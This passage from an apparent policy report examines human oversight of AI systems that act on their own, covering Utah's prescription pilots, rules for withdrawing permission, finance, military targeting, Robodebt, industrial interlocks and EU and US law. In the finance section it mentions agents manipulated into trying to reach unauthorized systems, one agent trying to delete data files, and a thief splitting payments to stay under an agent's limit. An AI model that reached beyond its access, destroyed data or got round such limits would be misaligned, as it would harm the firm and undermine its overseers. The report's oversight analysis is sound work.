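It recommended the middle option. A strict rule could exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate and may benefit most from the service.

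The Office argued mainly that the list of permitted drugs already left out those for which records matter most. Its own proposals weaken that argument. The same memorandum recommended that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor at around day 90. It also proposed a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. These extra conditions are a step towards a better rule, which would vary by drug and make records optional for an allergy tablet but compulsory for a blood thinner.

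The comparison with ordinary practice also does not account for scale, since a system that never asks about a particular symptom will miss it in every patient who has it. The patient's own doctor may not be able to catch the omission, because Doctronic does not alert the doctor to the renewal (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The company does send the information to Surescripts, where the doctor's records software may pick it up.

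### Nolla's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah went further and approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. As Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, doctors' review again has three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

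The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the limits. The system can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as azelaic acid. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne that can cause birth defects. Fixed rules make it block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

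Starting a treatment takes more judgment than renewing one, yet Nolla's system, which starts treatments, needs prior review for only its first 100 patients, while Doctronic's, which renews them, needs it for the first 250. Nolla's shorter review period is reasonable if the length of review depends on how much harm an error could do. A badly chosen acne cream usually causes irritation, and the patient can stop using it. A mistake with apixaban could cause a fatal bleed. The Office is likewise less willing to test uses in which a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

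The Office describes a stricter first stage than Bruce does. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription, and the company can apply to move on only after at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions "across hundreds of cases". It is unclear how 100 patients could supply hundreds of cases. But the Office is right to require a standard of performance as well as a number of patients, since a company could reach 100 patients with a poor system.

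### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system harms a share *p* of patients, independently of one another. The chance that *n* patients in a row come to no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Patients with no harm | Harm could still be as common as |
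|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single case of harm raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.95% after 500 patients.

The pilots will provide weaker evidence than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that someone notices every harm, and if only half are noticed, the limits double. During prior review, a doctor may also stop a harmful prescription, so an absence of harm reflects the doctor and the system together. Of Nolla's first 500 patients, only the last 400 provide evidence of what happens when the system acts without prior review. If none of them is harmed, the limit is 0.75%. If none of the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's second phase is harmed, it is 0.3%.

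A requirement based on total patients can also be met without testing a dangerous drug. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients would average 1.3 per drug, and Doctronic could have finished the first phase without any patients on apixaban. The Office has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs leaves the first phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, the first phase will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. The Office also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, from the list.

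Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the harm. For skin irritation, it would be excellent. For fatal bleeding, it would mean up to 600 deaths per 100,000 patients, and a regulator might reasonably ask for evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Reviewing 30,000 renewals to gather that evidence, at two minutes each, would take about 1,000 hours, or half a doctor's working year. That is a lot of work for a small pilot but manageable for a product that a company hopes to sell nationwide.

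The third phase will add little evidence about rare errors. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is dangerous, a 5% sample will include a dangerous renewal about once every 20 months. The state would probably hear of a dangerous renewal sooner from a pharmacist or an injured patient.

### Agreement with doctors and good outcomes

The pilots mostly measure whether doctors agree with the system, which is quick to find out. But agreement does not guarantee that patients get the right treatment. The doctor and the system may both wrongly accept a patient's statement that he feels fine, and a doctor who sees the recommendation first may just follow it. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, experts judged most of the red alerts appropriate, yet patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly do better.

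The results for patients could also be better than the agreement rate suggests. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If quick renewals keep people on their blood pressure tablets, a system that makes slightly more mistakes than doctors might still prevent more harm than it causes. After three months, there was little evidence either way. The Office had only anecdotes about benefits and had left most measures of them for later phases.

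A randomized trial could show how the system affects patients' health by comparing patients who use it with patients who renew prescriptions in the ordinary way. Researchers would count days without medication, side effects and hospital admissions in both groups. If 1% of patients normally had a serious problem during the trial, it would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2%, far more than the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases. Agreement with doctors is therefore a sensible measure for early decisions, but permanent permission should require evidence about patients' health. Utah's officials have listed clinical trials among several long-term models. Another is a "digital residency", in which the state would monitor a system much as hospitals supervise newly qualified doctors.

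### Two earlier medical devices

In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, software that checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. In the main trial, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 819 patients in primary care. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The researchers set the required scores in advance and compared the software with specialists who worked from more detailed images than the software received. This is a stronger test than asking Doctronic's doctors to judge a case from the information its system had collected. The authorisation was also narrow, because the software could only recommend a referral or another test in a year.

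Automated insulin delivery involves more risk because the device acts on the patient directly. The MiniMed 670G, approved in 2016, adjusts the background supply of insulin every five minutes, far too often for a person to approve each change. In its main trial, 124 people used it for a total of 12,389 days, and nobody had a dangerous episode of low blood sugar or acid build-up from a severe lack of insulin. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about nine a year per 100 users.

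The trial alone was thus fairly weak evidence of safety, but the device has other protections. It limits how much insulin it gives, measures the effect within minutes, and leaves automatic mode if its sensor readings become unreliable. Doctronic's system has much less feedback. After it renews a prescription, it may receive no information about the effect until the patient returns a month or more later.

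### When permission should shrink

A system should lose some of its permission to act when the evidence supporting that permission no longer applies. In the framework from Zheng and colleagues, an organisation can move a system from acting back to advising without rating its capability again. This makes a reduction easier to accept, because nobody has to prove the system has become worse.

**Model updates.** In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford University warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), offers some protection, because the company may offer only the services in its proposal and all parties must sign any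 amendment. But a new model could make different decisions without any change to the proposal. When the model changes, the company should return to prior review, as the warfarin clinic would, and rerun past cases, especially those in which doctors disagreed with the system.

**New patients or drugs.** Doctronic hopes to add some injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once its system has proved safe. A clean record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of how safely the system would handle these injectables. The new drugs should start in the first phase while the existing ones stay in their current phase.

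**Drift.** Performance can decline without any update to the system, as when the warfarin clinic's pharmacy introduced tinted pill boxes. Suppose doctors check 100 random orders a month and normally disagree with three. The clinic could restore prior approval whenever they disagree with eight or more. If nothing has changed, this would happen by chance in about one month in 100. If the true disagreement rate has tripled to 9%, the clinic has a 69% chance of detecting the change in the first month and a 90% chance within two. The clinic should choose the threshold in advance, because managers who have come to rely on the system will be tempted to explain away a bad month.

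In pilots like Nolla's, a company has 24 hours to report a critical failure or severe harm to a patient. The system then stops acting alone, and doctors go back to reviewing everything. This is a sensible default because the same fault may be affecting other patients, and finding out takes time.

For the warfarin clinic, the rules might look like this:

| Event | What the system may do meanwhile | What restores its permission |
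|---|---|---|
| A software update | Propose doses for a doctor to approve | No errors in 300 carefully checked orders |
| A new type of pill box | Act alone only for patients with the old type | The same test on photos of the new type |
| Eight disagreements in a monthly sample | Propose doses for a doctor to approve | A known cause, a fix and a normal sample |
| A serious bleed after a wrong order | Display results only | An investigation, then a fresh start under prior approval |

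These rules work only if enough doctors are available when a system loses some of its permission to act alone. If a company's system handles 1,000 renewals a day and each review takes two minutes, going back to full review requires more than 33 hours of doctors' time every day. A company with two reviewing doctors would have to leave patients waiting for their medication or rush the reviews. Before letting a company's system act alone, regulators should therefore ask how the company would cope with a sudden return to full review. They could also cap the number of patients at what the company's doctors could handle under full review.

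## Why do finance, the military, public agencies and industrial plants set different limits?

If the warfarin clinic's system places a wrong order in the morning, a doctor has until the patient takes the evening tablet to cancel it. A person supervising an automated trading program may have less than a second, while a benefits office usually has weeks before a mistaken debt demand costs anyone money. A rule that protects people in one setting could be useless or needlessly slow in another.

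Five features explain most of the differences. The table compares them for one typical action in each sector.

| | Share trading | Air strike | Benefit debt demand | Chemical plant control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Under a second to minutes | A minute in air defence, often days for a fixed target | Weeks | Seconds to hours |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only by trading back, often at a loss | No | The money, but not the distress | A wrong setting, but not an explosion |
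| People one fault can affect | The firm, its clients and other traders | Everyone near each target | Hundreds of thousands | Workers and neighbours |
| Is someone trying to defeat the system? | Often | Always | Sometimes | Rarely, apart from hackers |
| Can the affected person appeal? | Seldom | No | Yes | No |

### Lending

A bank can use one AI model for tasks with very different consequences. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four grades of authority that a financial firm can give an agent:

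| Grade | Credit | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve credit data | Retrieve market data |
| Recommend | Recommend loan terms | Propose trades |
| Act with approval | Issue terms that a person approved | Submit orders that a person approved |
| Act autonomously | Approve, deny or price a loan | Execute trades and adapt |

A bank needs more evidence at each higher grade of autonomy. When an agent only summarises an applicant's file, a loan officer can check the summary against the file, make the decision and give her own reasons. If the agent itself denies the loan, the bank has to explain what the agent did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that US credit law requires specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or an agent made it. An examiner may also ask about the decision six months later.

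Han calls the possible shortfall the Verifiability Gap:

gap = max(0, evidence required − evidence available).

The available evidence consists of an explanation that reflects how the agent actually reached its decision and the information needed to reconstruct the process. For a denied loan, that information includes the applicant's data, the version of the bank's policy that applied and what the agent's tools returned that day.

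A gap can open even if the bank changes nothing, because an outside company usually runs the model and updates it on its own schedule. In Han's experiment with credit data, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the bank's threshold. An auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the original denial, and the new model's explanation would not account for it. Han concludes that a bank should reauthorize an agent whenever its model, its arrangement of tools or the retained evidence changes materially.

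A system can repeat its decisions exactly and still make bad ones. A system that rejected everybody would be perfectly repeatable. Han found a milder version of this problem on real credit applications, where a system could be fully reproducible even after it had lost the ability to tell applicants apart.

Nobody can rerun a human loan officer's decision either, but the officer can answer questions about it. A bank can narrow this gap by giving the agent less of the decision. The agent could extract an applicant's income from her documents, and a fixed formula could then decide. The bank would keep the documents, the extracted figures and the formula. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer recommends a similar mixture of agents, fixed rules and human review. He has a commercial interest in this approach because he runs Taktile, which sells software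 for financial decisions. He also warns that a firm can automate a growing share of its decisions while approving more bad loans.

Wrongly denied loans are harder for a bank to notice than wrongly approved ones, because it sees when a borrower stops paying but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Appeals therefore give the bank evidence of wrongful denials as well as a remedy for the applicant. The bank could also look for these errors by having loan officers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's decision.

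### Knight Capital

Nobody can review automated trades one at a time, so faulty software can cause large losses before anyone stops it. On 1 August 2012, a fault at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm bought and sold more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million.

The software was not AI. SEC (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission statement on its case against Knight, traces the fault to code that the firm had moved in 2005. The move broke an unused function, which Knight left in its order-routing program. A botched update in July 2012 then allowed some orders to trigger that function, and the program could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

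Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and they were little use as human oversight because no one had the job of reading them and stopping the program.

The regulator found that Knight lacked a control at the point where orders left the firm, such as one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Trading programs often split a customer's order into many small ones, but even a limit of 100 small orders per customer order would have stopped Knight's program after about 21,000 orders, roughly 0.5% of what it sent. Knight also had not connected the account that received the trades to the automated limits on the firm's overall financial exposure.

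US regulators had already adopted a rule requiring such controls after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell more than 600 points within minutes, according to *Recent regulatory developments regarding market access rule broker dealers*. Brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. Exchanges have their own stops. US share trading normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day.

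These limits act as fast as the program trades, but they do not reverse the trades it has already made. Knight had acquired several billion dollars of shares it did not want, and would still have owned them after switching the program off. A firm that gives an agent a stop button therefore also needs a plan for the positions the agent has already taken.

### Financial supervisors' positions on agents

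Limits on one firm's program may not prevent problems that arise when programs interact. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes research from the Wharton School in which the behavior of AI traders raised concerns about collusion, even though they did not communicate or intend to collude. Firms that use the same model might also all sell at once, even if each stays within its own limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds no legal instrument that covers an agent that has authority to trade and calls on other agents.

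The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, listed possible controls in a June 2026 draft. For agents that handle transactions, these included human approval above a certain value, a second authorization, and no direct access to payment systems. The board acknowledged that people cannot realistically watch every decision in real time as firms use more agents. It also suggested that firms investigate reviewers who approve everything.

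The final guidance followed in October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents and called for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not reason like humans. That change was sensible, because a manager who has seen an employee handle 100 routine payments well can reasonably expect her to query a bizarre one, but an agent with the same record might just pay it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB describes a life insurer's tests in which people could manipulate agents into trying to reach unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

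The FSB's practices are voluntary, and national supervisors are at different stages. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three bank regulators issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It leaves banks to base suitable controls on their general risk management. The OCC, one of the three regulators, announced plans in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) to request information on how banks use such systems. In November, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

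Not all supervisors regard approval of each action as the main safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more. The FSB later called for more oversight, which is compatible with this view because it asked for approval only at chosen points.

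### Military targeting

A system that only nominates targets is formally decision support, because a person still decides whether to attack. But it can shape the attack by determining which names reviewers see, and how many. It may also present the evidence against each person and omit contrary evidence. If commanders want more targets, they can lower the score needed to enter the list, and the names this adds will tend to be more doubtful.

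Even when a system seems accurate, many of the names it lists can be wrong. Suppose a hypothetical territory has a million adults, 20,000 of them fighters, and a system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It will list 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so 35% of the names will be wrong. If all the fighters are men, a reviewer who checks only that each person is a man will remove about half of the civilians, but about 21% of the remaining names will still be wrong.

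The most prominent documented dispute concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the army authorized wide use of Lavender's lists after a check of several hundred names showed that it was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

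The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. They said they did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

In both accounts, people approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on how much those people checked. Outsiders cannot settle this without army records of how long each review took, what analysts opened and how often they rejected a name. If the officers are right, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person, and a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Many people on the list may never have been targeted in a strike, so the 3,700 figure is not an estimate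 of deaths.

Review is sometimes brief because a threat is approaching. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Iraq-Kuwait border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the battery's crew had waited. It also blamed broad classification criteria and a probable failure of the jet's identification equipment.

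The Patriot crew feared that waiting would get them killed. An analyst reviewing a man who sleeps at a known address as a potential target usually faces no such danger, so a 20-second review would be a choice about staffing and pace. Armies can reasonably accept quick decisions in air defence and require much longer reviews for planned strikes. They can also limit where and when an air defence system may fire, a protection that does not depend on anyone's judgment in the final minute.

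Current policies concentrate on weapons that choose targets themselves. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though some autonomous weapons need a senior review before development and again before use. Software that produces a list of names is not obviously a weapon, so the directive may not cover it. Countries that endorse a broader, non-binding political declaration, also from 2023 and led by the US, agree to train people who use military AI to guard against automation bias.

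In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, with three against and 15 abstaining. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Even a strict requirement for human approval would not solve the problem of target lists, because an analyst could meet the requirement by approving a name in 20 seconds.

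### Benefit debts in Australia

Benefits agencies appear to have the easiest conditions because they have time to check, they can repay money, and claimants can appeal. Yet under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. From 2016, an automated system compared the two. If they differed and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the system could divide the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

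This produces false debts for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for 13 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as if he earned A$500 every fortnight. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the system will calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits and bill him A$2,600 that he never owed.

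The tax data were often accurate, and a mismatch was a reasonable cause for an inquiry. Staff had previously treated mismatches that way, checking selected cases and sometimes contacting employers. The new system removed most of that work and required recipients to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips several years old. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In terms of the stages of automation, the system had moved from analysing information to acting on it, using the same data with weaker checks.

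A royal commission found in 2023 that other human checks had failed too. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings to a body that would have published the outcome, and it kept using the method on everyone else. In 2018, a law firm also concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left the advice as a draft. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a court case that one recipient brought.

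The tribunal members caught the error, but each appeal corrected only one person's debt and left the rule in place. An agency needs someone who must check whether a successful appeal applies to other cases, and who has the authority to pause the system while they check. Appeals also don't help people who never receive the letter, assume the government must be right, or pay because arguing is too hard.

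Checking a sample would have exposed the problem with little effort. If staff had compared 100 randomly chosen debts with payslips before sending any letters, they would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one false debt, even if only one in 20 was false. The agency had plenty of time to do this, since the debts were often years old.

### Interlocks in industrial plants

Industrial engineers have long assumed that a controller will sometimes give a dangerous command, so they use interlocks, which are fixed limits that hold whatever the controller commands. Suppose an AI system adjusts the heat in a chemical reactor that is safe below 10 bar of pressure. If the pressure reaches 9 bar, the interlock cuts the heat and opens a relief valve. It does this regardless of the AI system's reason for adding heat, and the AI system cannot switch it off.

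A good interlock has its own pressure sensor, simple logic and way of cutting the heat, and it goes to the safe position if it loses power. If the AI system makes a dangerous error once a year and the interlock fails one time in 100, the two will fail together about once a century, provided the failures are independent. If both rely on the same pressure sensor and it sticks at 6 bar, the AI system will keep heating and the interlock will do nothing. In the clinic, a second model that reads only the words "all doses taken" has the same weakness.

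Interlocks protect only against dangers that engineers anticipated and can measure. The reactor's pressure limit will not stop the AI system from ruining a batch at 8 bar, or from releasing a toxic product through a valve that the interlock does not cover. Staff may also bypass an interlock that trips too often.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, applies similar caution to AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. Predictive models can be used closer to the machinery, for example to detect early signs of a fault, while language models mostly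 belong in the business offices, where they process data exported from the plant.

CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system but gives it no lasting connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI system has no direct route to the plant's equipment. In their example, an AI system that predicts generator failures can only read data and recommend maintenance. A mistake might lead the operator to replace a part too early, which is expensive but seldom dangerous.

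Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. This requires staff who can still run the plant without the AI, so the guidance recommends that they practise checking its output against other sensors and their own senses.

Stopping a system can be unsafe, particularly on a power grid. Protective relays disconnect a line when they detect dangerous conditions, which protects the equipment but shifts the line's load onto other lines. In August 2003, a series of these disconnections helped spread a blackout to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A grid operator therefore has to plan for how the whole network will behave after an AI system or a line shuts down.

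### What carries over between sectors

A limit that the model cannot change is useful in all four settings. Knight Capital needed one on its total exposure, and a benefits agency could use software that blocks any debt not supported by fortnightly evidence of income. The limit should rely on information that the system did not produce, just as an interlock needs its own sensor. The right value depends on the setting, and engineers can usually justify a pressure limit more precisely than a bank can justify a $10,000 limit on payments.

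A limit has to work differently when someone is trying to get around it. If a thief learns that an agent may pay up to $10,000 without approval, he can trick it into making 20 payments of $9,900. The bank needs a limit on the total, and perhaps a check on each new recipient. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes letting small payments for approved purposes go through automatically, sending payments with a new recipient or unusual amount to a person for review, and suspending the agent's authority after a severe anomaly. A fixed threshold is safer in a reactor because physical processes don't adapt to evade limits, as long as hackers cannot reach the system.

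Logging can also be used across sectors, though sectors differ in who may see the logs. A rejected borrower can get reasons from the bank, but an army keeps its intelligence secret from the people it targets, so the army needs independent inspectors with clearance to read the files.

Human approval depends much more on local conditions. A trader cannot approve thousands of orders a second, but she can approve the strategy and its maximum loss beforehand. A benefits officer has time to check a debt before the letter goes out, and an analyst often has time to check a planned strike before it is launched. An organisation that has time for review but allows only seconds is choosing to give up most of the protection that review provides.

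Appeals can replace some checking of decisions in advance when people can get back what they lost. A bank might let an agent make small, easily corrected decisions if customers can quickly reach someone authorized to change them. A wrongly denied mortgage is harder to correct, because the seller may have sold the house to someone else by the time the appeal succeeds.

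## What does the law require as AI moves from advice to action?

When a bank's software rejects a loan application on its own, EU law entitles the customer to have a person review the decision. That rule may not apply if a loan officer made the decision with the software's help. Several other laws also distinguish advising from deciding, but they draw the line in different places, and some do not apply yet.

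### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their own view and contest the decision.

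Even when one of the three exceptions applies, an organisation can base an automated decision on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. At the warfarin clinic, a change of dose would probably count as a significant decision, and it relies on health data from blood tests. So an EU clinic whose system changed doses on its own would probably need each patient's explicit consent, unless a specific law allowed the practice. It would also need doctors to manage the patients who refused, since people cannot freely consent if they have no alternative.

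A dispute over credit scores made it much harder for companies to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, which the word "solely" seems to allow.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some that she believed was wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

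The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It was clear that Article 22 covers refusals of credit and that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The difficult question was whether a score is a decision at all, since a bank is free to ignore it. The court read "decision" broadly and relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

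The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so companies must comply with it even if nobody complains.

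A purely formal human sign-off therefore does not solve the problem. Suppose a loan officer signs every refusal but almost always follows the score. Her signature does not help the scoring company, because the legal outcome depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score. It may not help the bank either. The EU's data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision, and that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement.

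The CJEU did not specify how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement between a bank's officers and the scores would not show whether the officers rely on them too much, so the bank would learn more by planting wrong scores and counting how many the officers reject.

The ruling could also affect medicine. If an outside vendor proposes warfarin doses and the clinic's doctors approve nearly all of them without opening the photo, the vendor's proposal might count as the decision. This is less certain if the clinic runs the system itself, because the court was concerned with three-party cases. In that case, a patient could argue more directly that the doctors' approval was not real involvement.

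In a 2025 case about another credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a company must explain clearly how it actually used a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. An organisation that uses an agent would therefore need records of what the agent did in each person's case.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest ongoing requirements for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, such as scoring borrowers, screening job applicants or deciding on benefits, or its role in a regulated product such as a medical device. A system that only makes recommendations can therefore be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks without materially influencing a decision, but not systems that profile people.

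Article 14 requires a company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. They must enable the overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What an overseer must be able to do | In the warfarin clinic |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Know that glare can make it misread a pill box |
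| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that doctors tend to accept a plausible dose |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that "all doses taken" is the system's reading of a photo |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject or cancel the order for 6 mg |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt new orders and still see which ones have gone out |

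A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In the Pakistani trial, even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically did worse when it was wrong. Article 14's awareness requirement would achieve little if regulators accepted an on-screen warning as enough. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably demand evidence that the overseers catch errors.

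The article does not generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for some police and border work.

### When Article 14 will apply

As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with any of this. The oversight rules for systems in fields such as credit and employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, only six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

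| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A bank's credit-scoring system should fall under the earlier date. The clinic's system would probably fall under the later one if EU law treats it as a medical device. The delay also covers the duty to appoint competent overseers.

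Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. For now, data protection law is a bigger concern than the AI Act for a European bank that lets an agent refuse loans.

### Does oversight in advance satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight, their method of setting an agent's rules in advance, to be arguably in line with Article 14.

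Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use. Setting an agent's limits and inspecting its results arguably qualify, because both are part of each use of the agent. On this view, a doctor who sets the limits for this week's orders is overseeing the system in use, even though setting rules sounds like part of its design. This view draws on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automation, in which the supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. As automation increases, constant monitoring becomes less practical, so more of the supervisor's useful work comes before and after the machine acts.

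The wording of Article 14 partly supports this view. Oversight must suit the system's level of autonomy, and the overseer must be able to override an output, which does not necessarily mean examining every one. But she must be able to override it "in any particular situation". A doctor who set a 10% limit on Monday cannot override Thursday's order if she learns of it only after the patient has taken the tablet.

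Oversight in advance can therefore probably meet only part of the requirement. Baum and colleagues partly accept this, since they present their method as an addition to intervention during a task. The clinic would have a good case if it set limits in advance, held each order for a few hours so that doctors could cancel it, and gave them a way to stop the system, but a weak case if doctors could only change the rules for the following week. Courts are unlikely to settle the question before the article applies.

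### When decision support is not a medical device in the United States

US law has an explicit exemption for some medical advice. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Would the clinic's system meet it? |
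|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | An INR already in the record is fine, but the photo may not be |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Yes |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Yes if it suggests a dose, no if it sends the order itself |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on it | Only if it gives her the evidence and the reasons |

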